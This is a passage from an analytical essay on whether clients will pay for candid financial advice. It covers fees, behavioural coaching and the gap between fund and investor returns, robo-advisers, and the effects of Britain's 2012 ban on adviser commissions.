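So a fee may make clients more likely to follow advice without making them better at judging it. Charging would then help bad advisers just as much as candid ones.

The lab result also reverses the pattern at the German broker, where more sophisticated customers were more likely to accept the offer. Hung and Yoong (2010) found that people with low financial literacy chose to seek advice more often, but other studies that Sprenger cites found the opposite. More knowledgeable people may seek advice more often because they get better advice, or because people who know least sometimes don't realise it.

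Some field evidence also suggests that how clients pay affects how they treat advice. *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) studied advised clients of a German brokerage who could choose to pay a percentage of their portfolio instead of commissions on funds. It compared 699 clients who switched with similar clients who stayed on commission. The switchers asked for more advice, followed more of it and became better diversified, although the advisory service had not changed. The researchers argue that the switchers thought more highly of the service after switching.

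That is plausible, but the clients chose to switch. Someone who plans to use an adviser more has good reason to prefer a flat fee, because extra fund purchases no longer bring extra commissions. The fee may have attracted clients who already planned to use more advice, rather than causing them to want more.

People do not always ignore free advice. Brown, Bucciol and colleagues (2020) found in *Financial Advice and Household Financial Portfolios* that British households who received free financial advice held larger shares of their wealth in bonds and stocks than those who received none. However, households already thinking of investing were probably more likely to look for advice.

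### Free guidance on British pensions

The British government offers a free national service, Pension Wise, which gives people guidance before they take money out of a pension. Because the government provides it, people have no reason to suspect a sales pitch. An appointment covers when they can take the money, the ways of doing so, how each is taxed and how to spot a scam.

Take-up is low. According to Financial Reporter's *Fewer pension savers using regulated advice before accessing pots*, people opened 962,000 pension pots for the first time in the year to March 2025. They had used Pension Wise for 11% of these and taken regulated advice, which usually costs money, for 31%. Which?'s *Why fewer people are getting pension advice and how to find it* gives the Pension Wise total as about 103,500 pots and reports that users think highly of the service.

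Savers who already have an adviser have little need for Pension Wise, so the 11% slightly understates its use among those who might need it. If nobody used both Pension Wise and an adviser, savers without an adviser used the service for about 16% of their pots.

Many of the pots are also too small to be worth an appointment. *Pension withdrawals surge to £91 billion* (Lanyon, 2026) reports that in the following year savers fully cashed in nearly half of the pots they opened, and that most of those held less than £10,000. Small pots are only part of the explanation, however. An annuity turns savings into an income for life and the buyer cannot undo the purchase, yet buyers had neither advice nor guidance for more than half of the annuities sold, according to an adviser firm's retirement specialist quoted in *Demand for annuities rises but absence of advice a concern, experts warn* (Brearley,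 2026).

Pension Wise use appears higher when measured by people instead of pots. In *Most savers did not seek Pension Wise guidance in last four years*, Richmond reports that 60% of savers who had opened a pension in the previous four years had not used the service, according to a 2024 survey by the financial regulator. Up to 40% may therefore have used it in some form, although only 5% had met someone in person. Some of the gap between 40% and 11% may come from people who read the website without making an appointment, and from people who opened several pots.

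Pension Wise is a better test of whether people want free help than of whether they want candour. A session explains the options and their tax treatment, which will correct some mistakes, but it does not involve telling savers that their own plan is bad. Low take-up and satisfied users suggest either that people underestimate the service before they try it or that those who try it are already inclined to like this kind of help.

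### From take-up to willingness to pay

Charging for advice may change what people think of it, so if only 5% of people want it for free, it does not follow that even fewer would pay for it.

Suppose a customer values an hour with an honest adviser at €200 and puts the time and trouble of the meeting at €80. If they suspect that the free offer is marketing and expect only €60 of benefit from it, they will turn it down. But they would pay €100 to an adviser they believed to be honest, because they would still expect to come out €20 ahead. So the German take-up rate sets an upper limit on demand for that broker's offer in the summer of 2009, but not on demand for honest advice in general.

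Take-up also depends on what clients expect to gain, which can differ greatly from what they would actually gain. Trailing the market by 6% a year costs someone with €50,000 about €3,000 a year. Few people would refuse an hour's free help if they knew it might recover even a small part of that. Most of these customers presumably did not know how badly they were doing, and the ones doing worst were the least interested. An adviser who wants to sell candid advice to such clients has to convince them that they have a problem before they have agreed to listen.

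Accepting a free offer is also weak evidence that customers would pay for advice, since some of the 385 may just have been curious. A broker could measure willingness to pay better by offering randomly chosen customers the same advice at different prices, including zero. This would show how quickly demand falls as the price rises and whether a higher price makes clients more likely to act on the advice.

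Clients who ignore advice might still be willing to pay for it. The researchers compare their investors to patients, who often disregard their doctors' advice. Patients still keep going to the doctor.

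## Behavioural coaching and what clients say they value

Many financial advisers would say that clients already pay to be contradicted. Their best example is talking a frightened client out of selling everything in a crash, which can be worth more than years of fees. In a boom, they might stop a client from buying whatever has just doubled in price. The industry calls this behavioural coaching. If it is what clients are buying, the usual fee of about 1% a year is already a large payment for candid advice.

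### How Vanguard values coaching

The best-known estimate comes from the index fund company Vanguard. In *Quantifying Adviser's Alpha in the UK*, Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues (2025) estimate that an adviser who follows good practice can add 3 percentage points or more to a client's return after costs, over an unspecified period. Coaching is potentially the largest part, adding anywhere from zero to more than 2 points. Cheaper funds add as much as 1 point, and rebalancing adds 0.12 points.

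Vanguard sells advice itself and also sells its funds through other advisers, who are the intended readers of these estimates.

The 2025 edition supports the coaching figure mainly with an example, but an earlier Canadian edition from Vanguard gives more detail on the calculation. Vanguard compared 58,168 retirement accounts that people managed for themselves between 2008 and 2012 with the target date funds that matched their owners. Owners who never moved money between funds trailed the target date fund by an average of 0.19 percentage points, compared with 1.50 points for those who moved money at least once.

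This comparison includes no advisers. Vanguard assumed that a target date fund offers some of the structure an adviser might have provided. The gap between the two groups measures the value of coaching only if an adviser would have stopped the harmful trades without adding any. That is doubtful, given that the Canadian advisers chased returns in their own accounts. The comparison is better evidence for the value of target date funds, which people can buy without an adviser, than for the value of coaching.

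The example in the 2025 edition follows two investors from January 2019 to the end of 2024, each with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. One stayed invested and earned 62%. The other moved everything into cash at the bottom of the market in March 2020, returned in July and earned 37%, or £25,000 less on a £100,000 investment.

Six years of adviser fees at 1% a year would reduce the first investor's final wealth by about £9,500. Even if the adviser were certain to prevent the mistake, coaching alone would be worth the fee only to someone with at least a 38% chance of making it without an adviser. Most people are presumably less likely than that to sell everything in the worst month, and Kinniry and colleagues call the example extreme.

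### The gap between funds and their investors

The other common argument for coaching is that investors earn less than the funds they invest in. Suppose a fund gains 50% in one year and loses 20% in the next. It turns 100 into 150 and then 120, a return of about 9.5% a year. An investor who holds 100 in the first year and adds 1,000 before the second has 1,150 when the fall begins and 920 after it. The investor's yearly return r is the constant rate that would have produced the same result:

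100(1 + r)² + 1,000(1 + r) = 920,

which gives about −15%. The investor did much worse than the fund because most of the money arrived just before the fall.

Ptak (2026) makes this calculation for nearly 23,000 American funds in *Mind the Gap 2026*, a report for the research firm Morningstar. The average dollar in these funds earned 8.7% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the funds earned 9.9%. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is narrower than the 1.7 points Morningstar found for the decades ending in 2021 and 2022. In 2020 alone, the gap was about 2 points. Fortune (2024) reports that investors sold during that year's turbulence and missed the recovery.

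Ptak warns against the common view among advisers that panic and greed cause this gap. Someone who invests part of every pay cheque can also trail their fund. In *Investors Do Not Underperform their Investments* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017), Edesess cites a calculation by Pfau for an investor who added the same amount to an American stock index every year. This investor never panicked, but trailed the index by an average of 1.81 percentage points a year over the 20-year periods within the previous 32 years.

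Some of the gap seems to come from money moving between types of fund. The gaps within Morningstar's categories average only about 0.8 points, weighted by each category's assets at the start. Over the decade, investors took about $1.6 trillion out of the American stock funds in the study and put about $1.5 trillion into taxable bond funds. Many of them may have been rebalancing after shares had risen, or taking less risk as they got older. A good adviser might well have recommended either, but the moves widened the gap because shares kept rising.

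In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the previous year's edition, which also reported a gap of 1.2 points. They estimate that poor timing cost investors only 0.10% a year. Riley, one of those colleagues, attributes the difference to a hindsight effect in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026). Money that arrives after a good year has missed that year's gain, which opens a gap even if the money then earns a normal return.

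The example above shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the fund gains 5% in the second year instead of losing 20%:

| Fund's second year | Fund's return per year | Investor's return per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% | 9.5% | −15.2% | 24.7 points |
| Gains 5% | 25.5% | 8.9% | 16.6 points |

In the second row, the investor made a reasonable 5% on the new money and still trailed the fund by almost 17 points.

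If Fulkerson and colleagues are right, bad timing costs the average investor about $100 a year on $100,000, while an adviser charges about $1,000. The average can hide large individual losses, because people who happened to sell at a good moment offset those who sold at a bad one. A coach could be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise sell at a bad moment, but for a typical client it is hard to justify the whole fee by better timing alone.

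Using the gap to sell advice has another problem. Kinniry and colleagues write that people with advisers already own the large majority of fund assets. If so, much of the gap probably arose among clients whose advisers were supposed to prevent it. Advisers can reply that it would have been wider without them, but the gap itself is not evidence of that.

### DALBAR's larger figures

Advisers also quote DALBAR, a research firm that has compared investors with the market for over thirty years. DALBAR (2026) reports that the average investor in stock funds earned 17.16% in 2025 and trailed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 0.72 points. The shortfall was 8.48 points in 2024. Investors' self-control is unlikely to have improved that much in a year, and someone who held foreign shares could easily have trailed an American index in 2024 without making any trades.

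DALBAR's method may also be wrong. According to Edesess, it divides an investor's total gains by the total amount paid in, as if all the money had been there from the start. If someone invests $1,000, earns 20%, adds another $1,000 and earns 20% again, they end with $2,640, a gain of $640 on $2,000, or 32%. That works out to 14.9% a year over two years, although the money earned 20% each year. Over twenty years of steady monthly saving, the same method turns a 10% return into 3.57%.

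DALBAR's chief executive called the error fictional and said the firm uses actual account balances. The chief executive also listed fees, trading costs and cash holdings among the reasons investors trail an index, so DALBAR's gap would not isolate the effect of bad timing even if it were calculated correctly. *Testing DALBAR's Claims About Mutual Fund Investors* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017) used public data and also found that investors had done much better than DALBAR claimed.

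### Whether advised clients sell less

The most direct test of coaching would compare how much advised and unadvised investors sold in 2008, in March 2020 or in the spring of 2025. Vanguard's estimates do not include this comparison, and a simple version could mislead. It would understate advisers' effect if people hire them because they know they are likely to panic, and overstate it if clients are mostly calm people who trust professionals. Reuter and Schoar note that in the Oregon retirement plan, members who wanted a broker's recommendations were younger, lower paid and less educated than the others. A better test would follow clients whose adviser happened to die or retire shortly before a crash, much as the Canadian researchers did to measure advisers' influence on portfolios.

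Vanguard has studied the same investors before and after they took advice. InvestmentNews' *Vanguard offers new framework for financial advice* describes more than 44,000 people who had managed their own money until they joined Vanguard's combined automated and human advice service between 2014 and 2018. About two-thirds changed their share of stocks by more than 10 percentage points, and nearly three in ten cut their cash by at least 10 points. These changes were much bigger than those the German broker's clients made with free advice. But Vanguard's investors had chosen to join, perhaps because they already wanted to change, and the figures do not cover what they did in a crash.

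Kinniry and colleagues also note that, across the fund industry, investors used to hold the most stocks at market peaks and the fewest at the bottom, but that their allocations have stayed stable over the last seven to ten years, through two bear markets. They give coaching some of the credit. They also suggest that more people now own products that rebalance automatically. These products keep investors on course without anyone having to contradict them.

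### What clients say they are paying for

When researchers ask clients directly what they value, clients rank coaching low. In Morningstar's *Adviser Survey* (2019), American investors ranked 15 qualities of an adviser. They put "Helps me stay in control of my emotions" last and acting as a coach or mentor 13th. The survey covered nearly 700 investors and 161 advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *Morningstar study says advisory clients are stuck on investment performance*.

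When Morningstar asked advisers to guess what investors valued, they placed both items considerably higher than investors did. So advisers overestimated how much clients want this service, or at least how much clients will admit to wanting it.

Morningstar repeated the ranking in 2024. Helping clients reach their goals came first, with maximising returns close behind, according to InvestmentNews' *What services do investors value most from advisors?* (2024).

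The wording probably hurt coaching. To rank control of your emotions highly, you have to accept that you might lose control of them, and most people do not expect to panic while markets are calm. Vanguard used a more flattering description and got a different answer. Weber, Costa and Kim (2025), in *How to talk about the value of advice*, asked about 12,000 advised Vanguard clients why they get advice. Clients could first choose up to three reasons and then had to pick one:

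| Reason | Among up to three | As the single reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peace of mind | 68% | 34% |
| Someone to ask when needed | 55% | 12% |
| Better investment returns | 48% | 17% |
| Achieving goals | 46% | 16% |
| Saving time | 46% | 13% |
| Coaching | 19% | 2% |

Coaching did badly here too, but Vanguard described it as help with staying focused and following through on financial tasks, which is not quite the same as being talked out of a panic.

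Clients also seem to have little idea how much their advisers add to their returns. When Vanguard asked clients in a British survey to estimate the figure after fees, the average answer was about 6.5 percentage points a year. That is more than twice the 3 points Vanguard advertises, and most of the 8.7% a year that, according to Kinniry and colleagues, British shares have returned since 1901. These clients may be getting good service, but they cannot be judging it by its effect on their returns.

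### Why clients leave

Clients who change advisers mostly complain of neglect, according to *Putting a value on your value* (Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues, 2022). The paper cites then-unpublished research in which the top reasons for switching included advisers not getting in touch on their own initiative and being slow to answer calls and emails.

This is mildly encouraging for candid advisers, since being contradicted is not among the reasons clients give for leaving. But an adviser who avoids disagreements can't lose clients over them. Some clients may also describe a disagreement as poor service. "My adviser never listened to me" could mean that the adviser ignored their messages or refused to buy a stock they wanted.

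Kinniry and colleagues also expect clients to withdraw more money the further their portfolios fall behind the market, which makes it risky for an adviser to recommend restraint. If the adviser talks a client out of a fashionable share and it doubles, the client can see exactly what the advice cost, whereas no statement shows the money saved when the adviser prevents a panic sale.

### Restraint or reassurance

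This evidence may mean that clients pay in advance to be restrained but call it something else. Two-thirds of the people in Vanguard's survey said they would feel peace of mind if they knew their adviser was watching their investments and keeping them on track. Many advisers also begin by writing an investment plan with the client, and Kinniry and colleagues recommend reminding clients of it when they are tempted to abandon it. A client who agrees to this is arguably paying the adviser to disagree with them later.

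Another explanation is that clients pay for reassurance, and restraint comes with it. They want someone competent to watch over their money and answer the phone, and in a crash the most reassuring advice is usually to do nothing. This explanation is close to the trust model, in which clients pay to feel less anxious. It also fits the surveys better, since clients rank peace of mind first and coaching near the bottom, and they leave advisers who stop communicating.

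The distinction between reassurance and good advice matters little in an ordinary crash, but it matters a lot when the two conflict. A client who wants to put everything into technology shares during a boom is excited rather than anxious, and doesn't need reassurance. A client who has all their money in shares and needs it next year is right to be frightened, and telling them to stay invested would be soothing but bad advice. An adviser who tells every client to "stay the course" ignores these differences, and also protects their own income if they charge a percentage of the assets they manage.

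Evidence that clients value coaching during market crashes would show only that they pay for one fairly easy kind of disagreement, in which the adviser opposes what the client wants that week but supports the plan the client made when calm. The adviser has no such plan to appeal to when a client has believed in the same share for twenty years.

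## Robo-advisers as a test of demand for low-conflict advice

A robo-adviser is an automated service that chooses and manages a portfolio by fixed rules, usually with index funds and a low fee. It has few of the usual conflicts of interest, and it can keep clients to a plan they made when calm without anyone having to argue with them. If commissions were the only thing keeping good advice from clients, robo-advisers should have taken over much of the market by now.

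### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client answers perhaps a dozen questions online about their age, their income, when they will need the money and how they would react to a loss. The robo-adviser turns the answers into a risk score and matches it to a ready-made mix of funds. A cautious client might get 40% in shares and a bold one 90%.

The program then keeps the mix steady. Suppose a client invests $10,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the program trades whenever either holding is more than 5 percentage points off target. If shares rise by 30% and bonds stay flat, the portfolio is worth $11,800 and shares make up 66% of it. The program sells $720 of shares and buys bonds. After a crash, it sells bonds and buys shares while many investors are selling shares.

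Wealthfront, a well-known American service, charges 0.25% a year for this, or $25 on $10,000. If index funds earned 5% a year before costs and charged 0.05%, $100,000 invested in them would grow over thirty years to about $397,000 with a robo-adviser charging 0.25%, and to about $320,000 with a human adviser charging 1%.

The resulting portfolio is close to researchers' usual benchmark, because the designers largely built these programs from textbook methods. But the program uses only the information the questionnaire collects. It also relies on what clients say about risk, so a client who becomes overconfident in a boom can often get more shares by changing their answers.

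### The conflicts that remain

Many robo-advisers belong to firms that also sell funds. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studied Vanguard's combined automated and human advice service, whose clients had 97.4% of their money in Vanguard's own products. This did them little harm, since the funds were mostly index funds and cost 0.09% a year on average, but the same arrangement at a firm with expensive funds would be a serious conflict of interest.

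Cash holdings can create a less obvious conflict of interest. The brokerage firm Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee, but it kept part of each portfolio in cash and earned money by lending that cash through its own bank. In 2022 it agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had not properly told clients what this would cost them.

Wealthfront also earns more from cash than from investments, according to TradeInformer's *Wealthfront posts record $96.6 billion in platform assets as revenue rises 7%*, so it has an incentive to let clients leave their savings in cash. It does not seem to have acted on that incentive, at least recently, since Wealthfront (2026) reported that its clients moved a record net amount from cash into investment accounts in the quarter to October 2025.

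Reuter and Schoar warn that as robo-advisers become more complicated, clients and regulators will find it harder to notice bad advice. A simple portfolio of index funds is easy for an informed person to check, but most clients would not know how.

### A profitable but small business

Wealthfront had 1.49 million clients in June 2026, with $54.3 billion in investment accounts and $44.8 billion in cash (Wealthfront, 2026). Total client assets passed $100 billion in August (Sanders, 2026, *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*). That is small next to the human-advised market, where Morgan Stanley alone looks after trillions of dollars.

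Assets in Wealthfront's investment accounts grew by a third in a year, or $13.6 billion. If deposits had come in all year at the rate of May and June, they would account for only about a third of that growth. Rising markets probably account for most of the rest.

Clients' willingness to pay for advice explains only part of Wealthfront's net profit, which was 33% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $91.9 million, according to Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*. That works out to about 0.37% of assets a year. If the investment accounts bring in 0.25%, the cash accounts must bring in about 0.5% and supply more than 60% of the revenue.

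### Why owners have given up

Several large firms have closed or sold their robo-advisers. The Swiss bank UBS closed its British service in 2018, saying that the service's near-term potential was limited. Investec, another bank, closed its own a year later and said that demand for cheap online investment services had grown more slowly than expected. In 2024 Goldman Sachs, which was retreating from consumer finance, transferred its robo-adviser's clients to Betterment, a specialist firm. JPMorgan Chase closed its American service the same year.

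A robo-adviser can fail even if its clients are happy to pay, so these closures do not necessarily show that clients do not want the product. Wealthfront's average client has about $36,000 invested, so a 0.25% annual fee brings in about $90 a year. If a firm spends $300 on advertising to win such a client, it needs more than three years of fees to recover that money.

Vanguard had a much easier start because it already had clients. On average, those in Greig and colleagues' study had been with the company for almost 14 years and had about $758,000 in the service. At a fee of roughly 0.3%, each brought in about $2,300 a year. So the closures mostly show that a low fee on a small account does not cover the cost of attracting a new client. They are weaker evidence about what clients think of the advice.

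New firms are still trying to serve small accounts. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an AI adviser launched in October 2026 that has no human advisers and charges no advisory fee through 2027. Until it starts charging, its popularity will not show what anyone would pay for it.

### What clients want from a human

*Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto and Rossi, 2020) describes a survey by Rossi and Utkus of why American investors use advisers. People with human advisers mainly wanted peace of mind, access to an expert's opinion and someone to take over the decisions. Many did not know what they paid in fees. A robo-adviser's main selling point is its low price, which will not attract people who think their present adviser costs little or nothing.

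Robo-advised clients also seem to want a human adviser. In a survey in Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice*, 88% of them said they would be willing to switch to one. Vanguard presents this finding to human advisers as a business opportunity, so it had an interest in the result. People are also more likely to say they would switch when the question doesn't mention a price. Still, the finding suggests that many people use a robo-adviser because a human would cost too much or would turn them away.

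Greig and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at what clients did. In the Vanguard service, a program chose the portfolio, and a human adviser explained it and stayed in touch. The firm assigned new clients to whichever adviser had time, so the researchers could compare similar clients who had different advisers. They divided the advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed.

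| | Advisers who keep more clients | Advisers who keep fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The advisers had no noticeable effect on portfolios or returns, so clients were responding to something else. The more successful advisers met their clients more often in normal times, and their clients were less likely to quit after losses. The others contacted clients more after poor returns, when it was apparently too late to keep them from quitting.

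Among clients who quit, those with the less successful advisers more often said that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods, while those with the more successful advisers more often complained about the cost. So a human adviser may make it easier for clients to accept a portfolio they would not have chosen themselves, which is part of a candid adviser's job.

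Advisers may also keep clients simply through good salesmanship. Greig and colleagues estimate that having one of the more successful advisers is worth as much to a client as an extra 0.3% a year in returns, but they infer this from clients' decisions to stay. A charming adviser who kept people in a poor service would look equally valuable. The study also compares human advisers only with each other, so it does not measure how many clients would have left without a human to talk to.

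An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), considers whether people are uncomfortable with an automated adviser because they dislike dealing with it, expect it to do badly, or are unsure how well it will do. It finds that dislike and uncertainty mattered most. More experienced clients reacted less to market turbulence, presumably because they had seen how the service performed, but a good human adviser still made them about 21% less likely to quit.

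### When the client keeps the decision

Some robo-advisers only make recommendations, and these are a better test of candour because the client can refuse. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied one that a large French asset manager introduced in 2017 for employees' savings plans. It recommended a mix of the funds already in the plan and emailed savers when their portfolios moved too far from that mix.

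By November 2018, 646,884 employees could use the service. About 190,000 began to sign up, but only 14,635 subscribed, or 2.3% of those eligible. Price is unlikely to explain much of the low take-up, because a saver with average savings of €34,811 would pay about €257 in total over 17 years.

In a sample of those who dropped out, only 21% had a share of stocks within 15 percentage points of the recommended share. The rest were turning down a large change, much as most of the German broker's clients turned down the free advice they were offered. They may have disliked being told to change, or they may have lost interest before finishing the form.

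Subscribers were more willing to follow advice. They rebalanced after about 44% of the alerts, and when they did, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time. But during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, they acted on only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. After a fall in share prices, the program would typically recommend buying more shares, so clients were less likely to act when the advice went more strongly against their instincts.

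Subscribers lost little by ignoring the alerts. From September 2017 to June 2021 they earned 12.61% in total, compared with the 12.85% they would have earned with automatic rebalancing. Bianchi and Brière also estimate that subscribing raised returns by 2.6 percentage points a year. That seems high for people who increased their stock holdings by only 3 points, and the estimate falls to between 0.5 and 1 point if they assume constant expected returns. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data.

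D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a similar tool at an Indian brokerage. It recommended a better-balanced portfolio of individual shares, and clients could decide whether to make the trades. Clients who had held shares in only a few companies benefited most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified gained much less. They also traded more, which is a potential concern because the brokerage earns money from trades.

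The tool's users became less prone to several biases, including chasing returns and holding on to losing shares. This may be because the program does not use the price the client originally paid, much as the French advisers could no longer see their clients' losses. But the users had chosen the tool, and they were wealthier and more active than other clients, so others might have ignored it.

### Handing over the decision

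Most robo-advisers manage the client's portfolio automatically, selling assets that have risen and buying assets that have fallen without asking. The client gets the discipline that a candid adviser would recommend but never has to hear that they were wrong.

This makes delegation a substitute for candid advice. It works well for mistakes that come from neglect or panic, because an uninvolved client has fewer chances to make them. It does much less for a client with a strong opinion. Someone who is sure that their employer's shares will double has no reason to hand those shares to a program that would sell them, and can easily keep them while opening a robo-adviser account with other savings. Most clients who join have little objection to an index portfolio, so the number of clients is a measure of demand for cheap discipline but a poor measure of demand for advice that contradicts the client.

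Target date funds provide much the same portfolio with even less effort. Investors need only give a retirement date, and many American workers own one of these funds because their employer chose it as the default. Reuter and Schoar describe how the funds, which date from 1994, became the usual default after a 2006 change in pension law. Workers hired just before the change at first invested differently from those hired just after it, but within about five years the earlier hires had moved towards the same mix of investments without being placed in it.

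The Oregon retirement plan shows that delegation can be a close substitute for advice. When brokers were no longer available, the kinds of members who had wanted a broker's recommendations tended to choose target date funds instead. Many probably wanted someone else to make the decision, and a cheap fund could do that as well as a broker.

Delegation also seems to help in a crash. Reuter and Schoar cite a study finding that retirement savers who had delegated their portfolios were significantly less likely to change them in the first quarter of 2020. Advisers claim to provide this restraint through coaching, although people who delegate may be less inclined to trade anyway.

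However, people who have delegated their investments may stop seeking advice about their other financial decisions. In a group of American retirement plans, 2.9% of savers in their fifties who held a target date fund sought advice about their retirement income in a given year, compared with 8.3% of those who did not hold one. Savers cannot learn from a target date fund that they are saving too little or plan to retire too early. Those mistakes may cost much more than a badly chosen fund, and correcting them still takes someone willing to give the client bad news.

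## The United Kingdom's ban on commissions

At the end of 2012, Britain banned makers of investment products from paying commission to advisers who recommended them. New clients had to pay for advice themselves, at a price they could see. The ban was the main part of the Retail Distribution Review (RDR), a set of reforms the financial regulator launched in 2006.

### What the rules changed

Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* (2014), an early evaluation for the regulator, describes the commissions advisers used to earn. An ordinary fund typically paid 3% of the client's money at purchase and 0.5% a year afterwards. An investment bond, which is a life insurance policy used mainly for investing, paid between 5% and 7.5% at the start. Under the new rules, advisers set their own charges and agree them with the client.

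Advisers could keep the yearly commission on investments they had already sold, so commission income declined gradually. It made up 56% of firms' revenue in 2013 and still 16% in 2019, according to the *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) by the present regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

The reforms also raised the minimum qualification for advisers from roughly the level of school-leaving exams to that of the first year of university. They required every adviser to tell clients whether the advice was independent or restricted. Independent advisers must consider a broad range of products from across the market, while restricted advisers may limit themselves to certain products or providers. Europe Economics found that many clients did not understand the difference. In 2019, the 13% of firms that gave restricted advice collected almost 40% of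 the revenue from advisers' charges.

Advisers may still deduct their fee from the investment, so clients do not have to pay it separately. Many advisers also charge only if the client invests. In one survey that Europe Economics cites, 72% of people who had considered an investment product but not bought one said they had paid no fee. Charging this way suits clients who dislike sure losses, but it preserves the adviser's conflict of interest over whether the client should invest or repay debt. An adviser who charges 2.4% of new investments, the average in 2019, earns £2,400 if a client invests £100,000 and perhaps nothing if the client uses the money to pay off a mortgage.

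### What advisers sold, and what it cost

Sales of the products that had paid high commission fell quickly. Advisers' sales of investment bonds through online platforms dropped from £1.0 billion a quarter in 2010 to £0.2 billion in 2014. Sales of investment trusts, which had never paid commission, more than doubled on these platforms, though from a low base. Index funds also sold unusually well in early 2013.

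Banks had sold many of the bonds, and several banks were giving up advice at about this time, which explains part of the fall. But the banks had begun to leave well before the ban, whereas sales changed abruptly around the date it took effect. Advisers are unlikely to have all changed their minds about bonds in the same few months, so the abrupt change is good evidence that commissions had been distorting their advice. The accountancy firm KPMG suggested a less flattering reason for the move to cheap funds. If clients will accept only a certain total cost, a cheaper fund lets the adviser charge a higher fee.

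Not all advisers switched to index funds, however. In 2019 the average advised portfolio cost 1.1% a year before the adviser's own fee, and some cost 2%. A portfolio of index funds would probably have cost less than half the average. Many British advisers therefore seem to have kept recommending expensive funds even though they no longer earned commissions on them. We would expect this if they believed in the funds, as the Canadian advisers who bought such funds for themselves evidently did.

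Fund charges fell, but mostly because they no longer included the adviser's pay. A typical stock fund used to charge 1.5% a year, of which 0.5% went to the adviser and 0.25% to the platform that held the investment. Cutting the charge to 0.75% saves the client nothing if the adviser and the platform bill separately for the other 0.75%. Advisers' continuing fees averaged 0.8% a year by 2019, more than the old yearly commission. In 2014 Europe Economics could not tell whether clients were paying less overall. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton later estimated that the total yearly cost of advice and investments had fallen only from 2.86% to 2.56% (Fedorova, *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*).

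Visible fees did not lead to much competition on price. More than 80% of ongoing services charged exactly 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and the FCA found no noticeable difference between what clients got for 1% and for 0.5%. On £150,000, the higher fee costs £750 a year more. Although 72% of advised clients thought their fee was about right or good value, only 24% strongly agreed that they understood what advice costs. This fits the explanation that clients cannot recognise good advice, and suggests that many also cannot tell when an adviser is expensive.

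### The arithmetic of the advice gap

The advice gap is the group of people who would benefit from financial advice but do not get it at a price they will pay. It exists largely because advising a client with little money takes nearly as much work as advising a rich one. If it costs £2,000 to interview a client, research the options and write a recommendation, that is 6.7% of a £30,000 pension pot but only 0.5% of a £400,000 one. Firms told the FCA that just taking on a new client and collecting their details cost about £1,000.

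A firm that charges the average 2.4% needs a client with about £83,000 to recover £2,000. The average advised client had more than £150,000 under advice, and 40% of firms had a formal minimum for new clients. Most of the others served equally wealthy clients without a formal minimum. Some firms had set minimums of £50,000 to £100,000 around the time of the ban, although half of advisers in a 2013 survey reported a cut-off below £25,000.

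About 8% of British adults took regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year before the regulator's 2020 survey, up from 6% in 2017. The share was 17% among people with more than £10,000 to invest and 38% among those with more than £250,000.

The survey also asked people who had not taken advice but might need it how much they would pay for it. About a quarter said they would pay nothing. The table shows what most of the others would pay, next to the average initial charge.

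| Amount to invest | Most would pay no more than | Average initial charge (2.4%) | £2,000 as a share of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £100 | £240 | 20% |
| £25,000 | £250 | £600 | 8% |
| £50,000 | £500 | £1,200 | 4% |

For these amounts, even the average charge is well below £2,000, so a firm would lose money on the first year's work. That charge is already more than twice what most people say they would pay. Their answers are hypothetical, though, and people who have never bought advice may have little idea what it costs or what it could do for them.

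Price is only part of the problem, because few people took the cheaper advice on offer. Automated services cost about 0.8% a year, including investment charges, compared with 1.9% for a human adviser. Only 1.3% of adults had used one in the previous year, and the most likely users were confident investors who could have afforded a human adviser. Some firms stopped selling simpler, one-off advice because too few people wanted it. About two-thirds of people who might have needed advice but had not taken it said they did not need it. Some were surely right, but 37% of people with more than £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash.

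### Whether the ban caused the gap

Demand for financial advice had been falling for years before the ban took effect. The share of the population that had sought advice on any financial product fell from 25% in 2008 to 13% in 2012, while more people were investing for themselves online. Critics still often blame the ban for the advice gap. Before it took effect, the consultancy Deloitte warned that up to 5.5 million people might lose or give up advice.

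The number of advisers fell from about 40,500 in 2011 to 31,150 in 2014, and bank staff accounted for 58% of the fall. Most of the fall also came before the ban. The banks had other reasons to leave. Barclays blamed declining commercial viability when it closed its branch advice service in 2011, and the regulator had recently fined several banks for mis-selling. Banks also responded differently, with Lloyds keeping advisers only for clients with over £100,000 while the building society Nationwide at first hired more. Europe Economics concludes that the RDR was at most a partial and indirect cause of the banks' exit.

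Firms knew for years that the RDR's ban was coming, so a bank that left the market in 2011 could have done so because of it. But the total number of advisers recovered. The FCA counted about 36,400 at the end of 2019, compared with its estimate of 35,000 for 2012.

Advisers dropped some small clients. Survey data suggest that they dropped about 310,000 unprofitable clients in the year to early 2014 but took on 820,000 new ones in the same period. Among people asked why they had invested without advice, only 1% said an adviser would not be interested in them, and 7% said advice was poor value.

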